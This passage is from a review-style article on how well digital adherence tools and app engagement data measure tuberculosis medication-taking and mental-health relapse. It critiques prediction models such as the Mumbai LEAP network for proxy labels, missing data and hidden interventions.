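
Staff had corrected the records of 177 people to show them as adherent. The urine test detected the drug in 152 of them, so most of the corrections were right. The other 25 (14%) had no detectable drug, compared with 6% of the patients who had made enough calls themselves. A conversation with staff was therefore weaker evidence of adherence than the patient's own calls.

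A programme that can make only a few visits might still prefer the shorter list, because 27% of the people on it were nonadherent, compared with 18% on the longer one. With the shorter list, however, 45 of the 67 nonadherent patients look adherent in the record, so no one has a reason to check on them.

Subbaraman and colleagues attribute the missed cases to patients giving the answer they think is expected. Their interviews support this. At the home visit, 59 of the 77 nonadherent patients told the fieldworker they had missed no doses in the previous four days. Staff who ask the same question by phone would probably hear the same answer.

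The fieldworkers also asked when the patient had last missed a dose and checked whether too many or too few tablets remained.

| Measure | Patients flagged | Nonadherent among them | Share of all nonadherent patients caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls only | 259 of 608 | 47 | 70% |
| Calls and staff entries | 82 of 608 | 22 | 33% |
| Ever missed a dose, by the patient's account | 167 of 650 | 40 | 52% |
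| Missed a dose in the last four days, by the patient's account | 36 of 650 | 18 | 23% |
| Too many or too few tablets left | 80 of 650 | 16 | 21% |

Asking patients when they last missed a dose had an AUC of 0.65, the same as the calls, and needs no technology. It may work better than asking about the last four days because patients find it easier to admit to an old lapse. Of those who said they last missed a dose one to three months earlier, 20% were nonadherent on the day of the visit. But researchers did the interviews, and patients might answer their own clinic's staff differently.

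In some programmes, staff entries make up a large part of the record. *Engagement With Digital Adherence Technologies as Measures of Intervention Fidelity* (Alacapa, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.38 million treatment days from 9,511 tuberculosis patients in Ethiopia, South Africa, Tanzania, the Philippines and Ukraine. Patients used either an electronic pillbox or labels similar to 99DOTS, with codes that they sent by text message. The devices logged a dose on 84% of days. Staff entered a dose on 11% of days, confirmed a missed dose on 0.3%, and had no information for the remaining 4%.

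When staff decided whether a dose had been taken, they recorded it as taken about 98% of the time. This may be correct, but the analysis included no drug test to check it, and the entries relied on patients' own accounts, sometimes of doses from more than a week earlier. Among label users, 18% had a run of more than seven days without a signal in which staff had still not determined, a week after each missing dose, whether it had been taken.

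On the platform in these trials, a day without a signal is first recorded as unknown. It becomes a taken dose if a nurse phones and the patient reports taking it, or if a pillbox reconnects and uploads its stored log. A text message that fails to arrive is lost because the system does not resend it. Because records are updated later, a developer who trains a model on a copy of the database made the next morning will have different labels from one who uses a copy made a month later, for the same patients and doses. A developer who accepts only confirmed missed doses will have 3,975 of them in 1.38 million days.

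### Pillboxes and other devices

The preprint *The Performance of Digital Technologies for Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence* (Zary, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 13 reports of studies that compared a digital adherence technology with a reference measurement. Four of the reports concern 99DOTS, but two of those describe the same Indian patients.

The other two reports on 99DOTS are small. In Tanzania, urine tests identified 18 of 197 patients as nonadherent. Fifty-two patients had not called in the previous 48 hours, and 11 of them were among the 18. In the Philippines, six of 103 patients had not called, but all six had taken the drug, and the only two nonadherent patients had both called. Two patients are too few to estimate how many nonadherent patients the system misses there, but false alarms were common at every site.

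The best result for any device in everyday use comes from pillboxes in China. Researchers visited 319 patients at home without warning and tested their urine for rifampicin, a tuberculosis drug that turns urine red. Of the 106 patients who had not opened their box in the past 24 hours, 105 had none in their urine. Only five of the 110 patients with no drug in their urine had opened the box.

One likely reason the pillboxes did better than the calls is that patients have to open the box anyway to get the tablet, whereas a call is an extra step. Alacapa and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, with pillboxes logging a dose on 87% of days and labels on 76%.

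A study of 37 patients in Tanzania gave a much worse result. Flagging anyone with 95% or fewer of their doses recorded picked out seven patients, only three of whom were among the 15 that the isoniazid urine test classed as nonadherent. Flagging anyone with at least one unrecorded dose caught nine of the 15 but raised 18 false alarms. However, the study compared about six months of pillbox data with a few urine tests, each of which covers only a day or two. The researchers had also used the pillbox as the reference for judging the urine test, so Zary and colleagues had to reverse the comparison to get these figures. The poor agreement could come from the device, the timing, or both.

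Other pillbox studies used pill counts, which are a weaker check because a patient who opens the box and throws the tablet away looks adherent on both measures. The largest of these studies had 665 participants, who were taking medicine for latent tuberculosis infection. The pillbox flagged everyone whose pill count showed poor adherence, along with 40 people whose count showed good adherence. More than half of those false alarms came from the South African site, which had only 57 participants, so error rates can differ between sites even within one study.

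Two studies of tablets with a swallowable sensor found that the system detected at least 95% of doses taken in front of an observer. Neither study could show how often the system records a dose that nobody took. In Uganda, researchers trained a neural network to decide whether a video showed a patient taking medicine. Staff watched the same videos to provide the reference. The network recognised 95% of the videos in which they saw a dose taken, but correctly rejected only 55% of the others. This is one of the few results here about a model's own errors.

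Zary and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on calls and pillboxes as very low. The results vary widely, researchers rarely chose participants at random, and an uneven spread of results suggests that some studies may have gone unpublished. The reviewers mention that patients may want to hide missed doses and that staff may want to report good results, but the accuracy figures cannot show how often either happens. They also note that an earlier review of electronic monitors for HIV medicines reached similar conclusions, so the problem is probably not limited to tuberculosis.

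### Whether some groups are silent more often

Zary and colleagues report the Indian data separately for patients with and without HIV, which allows a rough check of whether false alarms are concentrated in one group. Among patients who had taken their medicine, about 35% of those with HIV had made no recent call, compared with 26% of those without HIV. So f differed between the groups, and a model given patients' HIV status could learn part of the difference.

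Here the difference would not have reversed the order of the two groups, because patients with HIV were both silent more often overall (40% against 28%) and nonadherent more often (17% against 7%). In the invented example with shared phones, the group that was silent more often was nonadherent less often. The Indian comparison also cannot separate the effect of HIV from that of location, since the patients without HIV all lived in Mumbai.

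Most datasets do not include a drug test, which makes differences between groups hard to interpret. Tadesse, Cusinato and colleagues (2023), in *Risk factors for poor engagement with a smart pillbox adherence intervention*, followed 1,262 tuberculosis patients in Ethiopia. Patients did not open the pillbox on 9% of treatment days. After adjustment for age and sex, the rate of unopened days was 21% lower in the wealthiest fifth than in the poorest, and 28% higher in patients with HIV than in those without. Single people who lived independently had a rate 38% higher than those who lived with their parents.

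These differences might reflect missed doses, since someone who lives alone has no one to remind them. But people who live alone may also travel more and carry a few tablets in a pocket, so they could take doses without opening the box. Tadesse and colleagues, like most programmes, use box openings as a proxy for doses taken, so their data fit either explanation. A model trained on the same records would predict more missed doses for poorer patients, whether or not they missed more.

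### App engagement and depression

No test comparable to a urine test can detect relapse, and interviews by trained raters are too expensive to repeat every week. In large, long-term studies, researchers therefore tend to compare app data with questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. These are a weaker reference, and if they are delivered through the same app, the answers will be missing when the patient stops responding there.

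RADAR-MDD, one of the larger studies of this kind, followed people with recurrent depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam for up to two years. Participants wore a Fitbit, let an app collect data from their phone's sensors, and received a short depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, every two weeks. PHQ-8 scores range from 0 to 24, and a score of 10 or more indicates significant symptoms.

In *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns*, Zhang, Pratap and colleagues (2023) grouped 614 participants by how much data they supplied over the first 43 weeks. The most engaged group completed a median of 20 questionnaires and the least engaged a median of four. At enrolment, the least engaged group had a median PHQ-8 score of 13, compared with 9 in the most engaged group. The difference was similar when the team grouped people by the amount of phone sensor data or Fitbit data instead.

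Despite the four-point gap, the groups' scores overlapped a great deal. Half of the most engaged participants scored between 6 and 15, and half of the least engaged scored between 7 and 17. App use is therefore a weak indicator of how depressed someone is.

The gap may also partly reflect where people lived. The median score when participants joined was 15.5 in Barcelona, 9 in London and 8 in Amsterdam, and the comparison between engagement groups did not adjust for this. When Zhang and colleagues modelled how long people kept supplying data, adjusting for site, age, phone and other characteristics, the PHQ-8 score was no longer clearly associated with stopping. Each extra point was associated with a 1% higher risk of stopping the questionnaires, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 3% higher.

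Matcham, Leightley and colleagues (2022), in *Remote Assessment of Disease and Relapse in Major Depressive Disorder (RADAR-MDD)*, split the same study's 623 participants into 378 with marked depression at the start and 245 with fewer symptoms or none, and compared how much data each group supplied. Of about two dozen kinds of data, three showed a statistically significant difference: the Fitbit activity log, app use and phone interactions. One such result would be expected by chance alone. The more depressed group supplied slightly less of most kinds of sensor data. For example, 19% of them provided less than a quarter of the expected heart-rate data, compared with 12% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

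The two analyses suggest at most a weak relation between depression and low engagement. Both compare different people, using depression at the start of the study. A relapse warning depends on whether the same person uses the app less in the days before getting worse, which neither analysis tests. Answering every third questionnaire may be normal for one patient but a sign of worsening in another who used to answer them all. People with schizophrenia may also behave differently from people with depression.

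In *Beyond counting clicks*, an editorial written after a two-day meeting, Cipriani, Ward and colleagues (2025) argue that confusion about engagement begins with how it is measured. Researchers use the term for minutes of use, completed modules, percentages of activities and many other measures. When a trial of an app fails, nobody can tell whether patients used it too little or whether it does not work. They compare this with drug research, where it helps to know both how a drug acts on its target and how much of it the patient took.

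They propose treating engagement as a process with four steps:

1. Decide in advance which data will measure engagement.
2. Set a threshold for successful engagement, also in advance, and justify it.
3. Explain how use at that level turns into engagement.
4. Link engagement to outcomes, which need not be symptoms.

For a relapse app, a team might choose completed daily questionnaires as the data and five a week as the threshold, reasoning that fewer would miss a sudden change in sleep. They would then have to explain why a patient who completes five is paying attention to the questions and not just tapping through them. Finally, they would compare patients above and below the threshold on clinical interviews, though many studies stop after choosing the data and threshold.

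The proposal would make untested assumptions easier to spot, but each team may choose its own measure and threshold, so two studies could follow all four steps and still not be comparable. A link between app use and outcomes would not show causation either. Patients may improve because they use an app, or use it more because they feel better, and some will stop because they have recovered. The editorial offers no new data on how the four steps work in practice.

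### How quickly patients reply

Zhang and colleagues measured response latency as both the delay before participants responded to a PHQ-8 notification and the time they took to complete the questionnaire. The most engaged participants took a median of 74 minutes to respond, while the least engaged took 302. Once they had started, the most engaged finished in 50 seconds and the least engaged in 62.

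The slower group was also more depressed, but the analysis compared latency with engagement, not directly with symptoms, so it does not show that slow replies are a sign of depression. Someone who is losing interest in a study may take longer to open its questionnaires and complete fewer of them, whatever their mood. Age probably does not explain the result, because the faster group was slightly older (median age 53, compared with 48). Zhang and colleagues also name familiarity with smartphones, daily habits, and a phone's battery and memory as possible influences.

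How much a slow completion time reflects illness depends on how much of the variation in times illness accounts for. If it accounted for only a fifth, then by the earlier formula for a noisy score, illness would explain an average of 2 of the extra seconds for a patient who took 10 seconds longer than the mean.

Comparing patients with their own past removes the effect of stable differences such as age, but not of factors that change over time. A patient might take 60 seconds to complete a questionnaire at first and 45 seconds after three months of practice. If a relapse then added 10 seconds, the patient would finish in 55 seconds, still faster than at the start. A replacement phone could also hide the change or create one where there was none.

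Reaction-time tests avoid some of these problems because every participant does the same task under similar conditions. RADAR-MDD included several tests of attention, memory and processing speed, delivered every six weeks through a separate app. Participants completed a median of only five of 17 possible tests. Matcham and colleagues suggest several reasons, including early technical faults, the need to switch between apps, and the concentration the tasks demand. People with marked depression completed about as many tests as the others, so the missing tests did not come mainly from the more depressed participants. Matcham and colleagues do not report whether people slowed down as they became more depressed.

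### What an unanswered prompt can mean

A patient who is relapsing may stop answering an app's questions because they can't concentrate, because nothing seems worth the effort, or because they are in hospital. Another patient may stop because they feel well and would rather not think about the illness. Distrust of the app is also ambiguous. Someone with schizophrenia may delete it because they have come to believe the phone is spying on them, which would be a symptom, while another patient may object to having their location recorded every ten minutes.

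Participants also drop out for more mundane reasons. Of the 126 people who left RADAR-MDD early, 14 had problems with the Android phone that the study had given them to replace their iPhone, and eight found the study too demanding or not what they had expected. The largest group, 47 people, lost contact, and the research team could not tell why even though it had been in regular contact with participants.

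Phone brand was strongly related to missing data. In the adjusted analysis by Zhang and colleagues, Motorola owners had about a quarter of the risk of stopping the questionnaires that owners of less common brands had, and Samsung owners had a little over half. The sample was small for some brands. One possible explanation is that manufacturers differ in how long they let an app run in the background. A model that treated missing data as a warning could in effect be flagging phones that shut the app down.

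People who are silent on one channel are also often active on another. Of the 204 people who completed the fewest questionnaires, 91 belonged to the group that supplied the most Fitbit data. A system that used only the questionnaires would have counted these 91 as out of contact, even though they were still wearing the wristband.

### Using missing data in a model

Silence can still be a useful signal if patients who are getting worse go silent much more often than the rest. The ratio of the two rates determines how useful it is. In the Indian study, nonadherent patients were 1.8 times as likely as adherent ones to be silent. Nonadherence was therefore more common among silent patients (18%) than among patients overall (11%).

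Relapse is usually rarer than nonadherence, so the same ratio would give a silent patient a lower probability of relapse than of nonadherence. If 2% of patients relapse in a given month and silence is 1.8 times as common among them as among other patients, a silent patient has a 3.5% chance of relapse. Silence would have to be 49 times as common among relapsing patients for that chance to reach 50%.

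Ordinary apps cannot come close to this, because nearly everyone stops using them. Cipriani and colleagues cite a study of 93 popular mental health apps in which fewer than 5% of users still opened the app after two weeks. If 95% of well patients stop opening an app, and every patient who relapses stops too, stopping is still only 1.05 times as common among those who relapse.

Developers can handle gaps in the data in several ways, each of which assumes something about why the data are missing. Deleting incomplete records assumes that the patients who remain resemble those who left. If sicker patients are more likely to leave, the remaining data will make the group look healthier than it is. As a rough illustration, if half the patients score 9 on the PHQ-8 and complete 20 questionnaires each, while the other half score 13 and complete four each, the patients' average score is 11, but the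 average across all completed questionnaires is 9.7.

Estimating a patient's missing answers from their other answers assumes that the patient was in a similar state on the days they didn't respond. This may be reasonable if the phone's battery was flat, but it would remove evidence of a relapse if the relapse was why the patient stopped answering.

The third option is to give the model a feature that marks each missing answer. The model can then learn any relation between missing answers and the label, including relations that arise from phone brand or poverty. As with other features, this is mostly harmless if the label comes from a clinical interview. If the label is a later missed check-in, the model will learn that people who miss check-ins tend to miss later ones, and it will look accurate for that reason alone.

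Digital sensing studies can avoid heavy dropout. *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* (2026) describes a project that enrolled more than 4,000 people with widely varying levels of depression. Most stayed for a full year of almost entirely remote data collection, and most participants in each age, sex and ethnic group followed the protocol throughout. When few well people drop out, f is low and silence is more likely to be a useful signal.

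Rates from a research project may not carry over to an ordinary clinic. Staff in RADAR-MDD contacted participants about broken wristbands, app faults and overdue assessments. The median number of contacts was five for participants who completed the fewest questionnaires and three for those who completed the most. The study also paid people for joining and for some assessments, and let them keep the Fitbit. A clinic that offers none of this would probably see more missing data from patients who are well, and would need to measure its own rates before drawing conclusions from missing data.

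## Prediction studies of nonadherence

Urine tests show that many missed calls do not mean missed doses, but they cannot show what a model learns from thousands of such calls. Killian, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data*, trained a model on 99DOTS records from Mumbai. They explain that the records could mislead a model because health workers' visits were missing and some patients apparently took their medicine without calling. More recent models use pharmacy refills or pill bottles instead of calls. Most of these studies test predictions against the same kind of record that supplied the training labels, so they give only indirect evidence on the second of the four questions, whether a model learns the difference between proxy and construct.

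### The Mumbai model

The data cover 16,975 patients at 252 health centres between February 2017 and September 2018. About two thirds of the 2.1 million dose records came from patients' calls, and staff entered the rest by hand.

The label comes from the dashboard that health workers use. A patient's attention level becomes "high" after four or more missed doses in seven days and returns to "medium" when the count falls to one or none. With two or three missed doses, the level does not change. A dose counts as missed if the day has neither a call nor a staff entry. For a patient at medium attention, the model uses the past week's data to predict whether the level will become high in the next week.

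Killian and colleagues built a neural network called LEAP for this task. For each day of the past week, one part processes whether the system logged a dose and how many doses the patient had missed since treatment began. Another part processes patient features, such as age band, sex, treatment centre, and how much the time of the daily call varies. The network combines their outputs into a single risk score.

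In one example, LEAP gave a patient a higher score partly because the patient had missed two days of calls and then made three calls in one day, apparently to catch up. The label counts the two days without calls as missed doses, whether the patient skipped the doses or took them on time and forgot to call.

The dashboard's own method counted the doses a patient had missed in the past week. Killian and colleagues flagged everyone with at least three missed doses, then set LEAP's threshold to give the same false alarm rate. LEAP correctly identified 248 cases of patients who went on to reach high attention, compared with 204 for the count. Between being flagged and reaching high attention, the patients in these cases missed 360 doses for LEAP and 204 for the count. The difference in doses is larger, probably because a patient who has already missed three is often only one short of high attention,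 while LEAP can flag people earlier.

Both comparisons measure success by dose records. No one tested these patients for the drug, so the 360 "missed doses" are days without a record, and some patients may have taken their tablets on those days.

How the researchers split the data may also favour LEAP. They cut the records into 16,015 samples, each with a week of inputs followed by a week of outcomes, and set aside a random quarter for testing. The same patient could therefore appear in both training and test data, and the outcome week of a test sample could be the input week of a training sample. A simple count of missed doses needs no training and so cannot benefit from this overlap, which means LEAP's lead of 44 cases might be smaller among new patients.

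### Visits missing from the training data

Mumbai's health workers texted, phoned and visited patients who missed doses, but they rarely recorded doing so. Suppose a patient misses a week of doses, receives a visit, and then takes every dose the following week. The data would usually show the improvement but not the visit. A model trained on these data without adjustment, which Killian and colleagues call a naive model, would predict that the next patient with the same record will also take every dose the following week. If the programme then decided not to visit that patient, the patient might continue to miss doses.

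In a hypothetical example, a health worker has time for 100 visits a week and has always visited group A, the 100 patients who missed treatment for the whole previous week. The 100 patients in group B missed two days and get no visits.

| Group | Would miss doses next week if visited | Would miss doses next week if not visited |
|---|---|---|
| A: missed the whole week | 20 | 70 |
| B: missed two days | 10 | 40 |

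Under the old routine, 20 patients in group A and 40 in group B miss doses the next week. A naive model learns these rates exactly and ranks B as the riskier group. If the worker follows the ranking and visits B instead, 70 patients in A and 10 in B miss doses, so the total rises from 60 to 80.

The naive model predicts who will miss doses under existing care, but the programme needs to know who would miss them without a visit. The model would pass any test on the old data, because its predictions are correct as long as the visits continue as before. This problem would arise even if every call were a perfect record of a dose.

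Killian and colleagues could not identify the visits, so they used the dashboard as a proxy for them. Staff in Mumbai had told them that home visits went mainly to nonadherent patients. They therefore assumed that only patients at high attention might receive one, and built each training sample as follows:

1. Choose a patient who is at medium attention.
2. Follow the patient's record for up to seven days.
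3. If the level stays at medium, label the sample 0. By assumption, nobody visited the patient that week.
4. If the level becomes high, label the sample 1 on that day and ignore the days after it, when a visit might have taken place.

They also left out the first week and last day of treatment, when contact with staff is likely, and samples in which staff had entered more than two doses during the input week.

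The method depends on health workers not visiting patients at medium attention. India's guidelines from 2005 required a visit after a single missed dose, and later versions leave the decision to the worker, so some workers may have visited earlier. The four steps exclude new visits, but the effect of a past visit could remain in the data. A visit last week may be the reason a patient is back at medium attention, and the patient may keep taking tablets for a while because of it.

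Texts and phone calls also remain in the data, because Killian and colleagues considered them cheap enough to continue for everyone. A low score from LEAP therefore means a patient is at low risk as long as the usual reminders continue. Killian and colleagues did not train a naive model for comparison, so their results cannot show how much the exclusions helped.

The same problem can arise in data from carefully run drug trials. *Medication Adherence Behavior Assessed Using a Digital Bottle Cap* (2026) analyses records from one such trial. The caps sent patients no reminders, but four missed doses in a row triggered a message to the study team, who were advised to contact the patient. A model trained on such records without data on these contacts could underestimate the risk after a long gap.

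### Patients who take their tablets without calling

Nearly 15% of the patients with a recorded treatment outcome had called on fewer than a quarter of days yet had a favourable outcome, meaning staff recorded them as cured or as having completed treatment. Killian and colleagues conclude that these patients took their medicine regularly but did not call. They point out that the dashboard and LEAP would both class such patients as high risk, so health workers would have to check on them by other means.

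They then tried to identify these patients from the first seven days of treatment, using data from 7,265 patients, of whom 1,124 belonged to the group. The number of missed doses on the dashboard that week predicted membership barely better than chance. The number of doses entered by staff predicted it nearly as well as the machine-learning models did. A model that used only demographic details and the treatment centre had some success, mostly because of the centre. One possible explanation is that staff at some centres see their patients often and enter the doses themselves, so the patients have little reason to phone.

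This suggests that the rate at which adherent patients fail to call (f in the earlier formula for label error) differs between centres. LEAP takes the treatment centre as an input, so it could learn part of that difference and give higher scores to patients at centres where few people call.

The comparison of 248 cases with 204 would probably not show this, because it can have included few of these patients. Someone who almost never calls stays at high attention and does not qualify for a sample. If staff enter most of the doses instead, the sample exceeds the limit of two staff entries. The exclusions that deal with hidden visits therefore also remove many of the patients whose calls are most misleading, though those patients would still be on a health worker's list.

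A favourable outcome does not prove that a patient took every dose. Some people recover despite missing tablets, and staff can record treatment as completed without a final laboratory test to confirm a cure. A centre that readily enters doses on patients' behalf may also be quick to record their treatment as complete. Staff entries were sometimes wrong in the Indian urine-test study, so some of the 15% in Mumbai had probably missed doses, though the number is unknown.

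### Models trained on refills and pill bottles

Refill records don't require a daily call, but they show only that a patient obtained the medicine. In *Prediction of adherence to treatment with statins and anti-platelet drugs*, Tannous, Vinker and colleagues (2026) predict the share of days in the year after a stroke or a transient stroke-like attack on which a patient has medicine available. Their only predictor is the number of days covered in the first 90. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the formula predicts coverage of about 16% for a patient with none of those 90 days covered and about 88% for one with all of them covered.

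The model explained 67% of the variation in yearly coverage for statins and 56% for antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, which prevent clots. Because the first 90 days are part of the year being predicted, early coverage would explain about 10% of the variation even if it had no relation to coverage in the other 275 days, assuming coverage varied equally in both periods. Most of the result therefore reflects a tendency for people to continue refilling, or not refilling, as they did in the first 90 days.

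That tendency may not match how patients take their medicine. In Israel, where the study took place, people can buy low-dose aspirin without a prescription. Someone who always buys it that way has no recorded refills in the first 90 days or the rest of the year. The model correctly predicts low coverage, but it flags a patient who may be taking aspirin every day. A model trained on calls similarly flags a patient who takes tablets without phoning. Tannous and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify whether patients took the medicine they collected.

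The statin data may contain another source of error. At least a quarter of the patients had no coverage during the year, and the study's listed exclusions do not remove people who were never prescribed a statin. If the data included such patients, the model was partly predicting doctors' prescribing decisions.

In *A computational framework for longitudinal medication adherence prediction in breast cancer survivors*, Kaur, Gonzales and colleagues (2025) used about seven months of daily data from the electronic pill bottles of 32 women prescribed a daily hormone tablet. They had left out the first month, when many of the women were unusually adherent or still getting used to the bottle. They count a day as adherent if the woman opened the bottle between 18 and 30 hours after the previous opening. They describe the bottle data as "ground truth" for adherence, but acknowledge that the model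 relies on the assumption that opening the bottle means taking the tablet.

The time limits also cause errors. A woman who takes her tablet at 7 a.m. on Friday, 2 p.m. on Saturday and 7 a.m. on Sunday has taken one every day, but the gaps are 31 and 17 hours, so both weekend days count as nonadherent. In the model, nonadherence was more likely at weekends, which may partly reflect women getting up later.

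*Multimodal Sensing and Modeling of Endocrine Therapy Adherence in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Yuan, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) used the same definition with 18 women, who also wore a Fitbit and answered questions on their phones. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Study | Label | Test of whether patients took the drug | How training and test data differ | Result |
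|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannous and colleagues | Share of days in a year covered by refills | None | Heart attack patients for training, stroke patients for testing | Explains 67% of variation for statins and 56% for antiplatelet drugs |
| Kaur and colleagues | Bottle opened 18 to 30 hours after the last opening | None | Different women in training and test data | 87% of days correct, including 78% of nonadherent days |
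| Yuan and colleagues | Same as Kaur and colleagues | None | Each woman held out in turn | Balanced accuracy of 0.73 from bottle data, 0.64 from questionnaires and 0.62 from Fitbit data |

These studies separate training from test data more strictly than the Mumbai study did. But splitting the data by patient cannot remove an error that stays the same within each patient, because the model still receives the test patient's recent record as input. If a woman takes out a week's tablets every Sunday, a model can learn from other women's records that a closed bottle tends to stay closed and correctly predict that her bottle will stay closed, even though she takes every tablet.

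In all three studies, earlier values of the proxy were among the strongest predictors of later ones. People who take their medicine regularly tend to continue, and so do people who use the device regularly. Without a drug test, researchers cannot tell how much of a model's accuracy comes from each habit. Mamun, Cook and Ghasemzadeh (2025), in *AIMI*, forecast missed doses from phone sensors and past medication records with 93% accuracy, and found that personalised training improved the forecasts. If the labels come from a device, personalised training can also fit a model more closely to how each patient uses the device, so the same uncertainty can affect these models.

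Some models for HIV care predict clinic attendance instead. *Triaging Clients at Risk of Disengagement from HIV Care* (2025), from South Africa, defines an interruption in treatment as no clinic visit within 28 days of a scheduled appointment. *Applying Machine Learning to Predict Loss to Follow-Up* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.896 for a model trained on more than 115,000 records from Haiti. If a programme aims to keep patients coming to the clinic, attendance is close to a direct measure of that goal. It becomes a proxy when staff use it to judge whether patients are taking their tablets, because someone may attend every appointment and still miss doses.

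Video can provide a label closer to the act of taking medicine. *Artificial intelligence-based tools for patient support to enhance medication adherence* (2025) describes a 2020 model that predicted adherence from patients' dosing history, which a phone app recorded by filming each dose. Human reviewers checked the recordings that the software marked as suspicious. However, trial staff could text or phone patients who missed doses, so hidden interventions could still be a problem for a model trained on these data.

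Better labels do not guarantee a good test either. Sekandi, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe the Ugandan network that recognises whether a video shows someone taking medicine in *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Monitoring of Medication Adherence*. They split the data by video, not by patient, and their 497 usable videos came from only 51 people, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. They also discarded 157 unclear videos, but a working clinic would have to assess such videos.

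### Whether a crude proxy is good enough for ranking

A developer could defend these labels by arguing that a nurse only needs to know whom to contact first. In theory, a poor label can still rank patients correctly if its error rates are the same or nearly the same for everyone.

The best evidence for this defence comes from another model in the Mumbai study, which used the first 35 days of dose records to predict the final treatment outcome. Of 4,167 patients, 433 died, were lost to follow-up, or had treatment that failed. To catch 80% of these 433, the programme would have to flag 70% of the other patients if it counted missed doses, but only 42% if it used LEAP. By these figures, about 18% of LEAP's flags would be correct, compared with 12% for the count and 10% for patients picked at random. Dose records can therefore help rank patients by their risk of an outcome that matters more than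 calls.

Part of that success may have little to do with medicine, because patients who are lost to follow-up have broken off contact with the programme and may stop calling before they stop attending. The researchers excluded patients for whom staff had entered more than half of the first 35 days, so the result may not apply where staff entries are common.

The patients who rarely called but did well are evidence against the defence. They made up about 15% of those with a recorded outcome, while only about 10% of patients had an unfavourable outcome. Even if everyone with an unfavourable outcome had rarely called, a list of patients who rarely called would be around 60% people who did well. The list might still be useful, since an unfavourable outcome could be up to four times as common on it as among all patients. But if many of the patients with unfavourable outcomes called regularly,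 the list could be little better than chance.

LEAP might also lose its advantage over the simple count if researchers measured doses instead of calls. In the urine-test study, 27% of the patients flagged by the full 99DOTS record were nonadherent. If that share applied to the 204 cases found by the count, about 55 would be nonadherent. LEAP's 248 cases would include more nonadherent patients only if the share among them were above 22%. LEAP could therefore lose its lead if it were modestly more likely than the count to pick patients who take their tablets without calling.

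A good overall ranking may also matter less than finding the right patients to visit. Killian and colleagues simulated a health worker who visits one area of the city each day, and counted a success for each patient the worker reached on or before their first missed dose. A version of LEAP trained directly to maximise these successes achieved about 15% more of them than the original, even though its AUC was lower than those of the original and the simple count. Its predictions were worse overall but better in areas where a visit would reach several patients in time.

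The new training target still defines a missed dose as a day without a record, and the simulation treats reaching a patient in time as a success. The study therefore shows that a model can be trained to perform better on the proxy, but it doesn't answer the third question, whether doing so widens the gap between proxy and construct. That would require urine tests from the patients each version selects, but Killian and colleagues had only anonymised records and had not yet deployed the model.

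## Prediction studies of relapse

Relapse models usually take their labels from clinicians, while most adherence models take theirs from the device that supplies the features. A good score is therefore better evidence that a relapse model has detected illness. But relapses are rare, the clinical label is itself a proxy, and much else can change in a patient's life in the month before a relapse. The studies only partly answer the second of the four questions, whether a model learns the difference between proxy and construct. None compares weaker with stronger pursuit of a proxy or tests whether patients benefit.

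### What counts as a relapse

Much of the data comes from CrossCheck, a phone system that researchers gave to patients of a psychiatric hospital in New York. *Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data* (Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2020) counted a relapse if a patient was in a psychiatric ward, injured themselves, had suicidal or homicidal thoughts of clinical concern, or harmed another person or property. A marked increase in care, such as a higher dose, counted only if the patient's symptom score had also risen by 25%.

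In *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia*, Henson, D'Mello and colleagues (2021) relied more on clinicians' judgement. They counted as relapse a hospital admission, a 25% rise on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a rating of "much worse", or the view of the patient's own clinician that care had increased or symptoms needed immediate attention. No participant was admitted to hospital. Clinicians' judgement or medical records identified relapse in 23 participants, the symptom scale in four and the rating in two.

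An admission label would therefore have recorded no relapses in that study. Henson and colleagues suggest that their patients were fairly stable or had good access to care, and expect different results where resources are scarcer. Suppose three women start hearing voices again in the same week. The first sees her psychiatrist the next day, takes a higher dose and stays at home. The second lives far from any clinic and gets no help until she needs a hospital bed. The third is as ill as the second, but the hospital sends her home because the ward is full or her insurer refuses to pay. An admission label would record a relapse only for the second woman. A model trained on that label could learn who has insurance and who lives near a clinic. If the health service closed a ward, recorded relapses would fall without anyone being healthier.

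Studies that rely on self-report can also miss relapses. In *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023) identified relapses from medical records and monthly interviews, and acknowledge that patients may not have mentioned some of them. Of the 20 relapses they classified by type, five involved an admission.

A single label also combines patients who behave in opposite ways. *Smartwatch-Derived Digital Phenotypes Relate to Psychopathology Dimensions* (2025) notes that one study linked relapse to less time at home, while others linked social withdrawal and similar symptoms to more time at home. A model that fits one pattern to all patients could assign time at home no predictive value, even if it changes before every relapse.

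### Looking for departures from a usual pattern

Anomaly detection avoids this problem by looking for any departure from a person's usual behaviour, whatever its direction. Adler and colleagues did this in six steps:

1. Summarise each hour of phone data, including movement, location, calls, texts, screen use, nearby conversation and estimated sleep.
2. Set aside the 30 days before each relapse, and treat all other days as days of relative health.
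3. Train a neural network on healthy days to compress each hour's data into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the original. It should reconstruct familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly.
4. Score each hour by how far its reconstruction error lies from the usual errors, and average the scores over the day.
5. Choose a cut-off for each patient, and call any day above it an anomaly.
6. Compare how often anomalies occur in the 30 days before a relapse and on other days.

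The data covered 20,137 days from 60 patients. Eighteen patients relapsed a total of 25 times, and 726 days (3.6%) fell in the 30 days before a relapse. For the median patient who relapsed, the best model flagged 25% of the days in that 30-day window and 12% of other days. If those rates applied to all the data, about 7% of flagged days would fall in the window, twice the share among days picked at random. Results varied widely between patients, and for some the model flagged most of the healthy days.

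Even this result may be too favourable. Adler and colleagues chose each patient's cut-off to give the best ratio of hits to false alarms on some of the days before that patient's own relapse, then tested it on the remaining days. Fourteen of the 18 patients relapsed only once, so their tuning and test days came from the same month. A visitor that month might have made all those days look unusual. A clinic also couldn't set a cut-off this way for a patient who had not yet relapsed while using the app. Adler and colleagues caution that their method might produce a steady anomaly rate in a pre-relapse period of any length, because it is tuned to find differences in that period.

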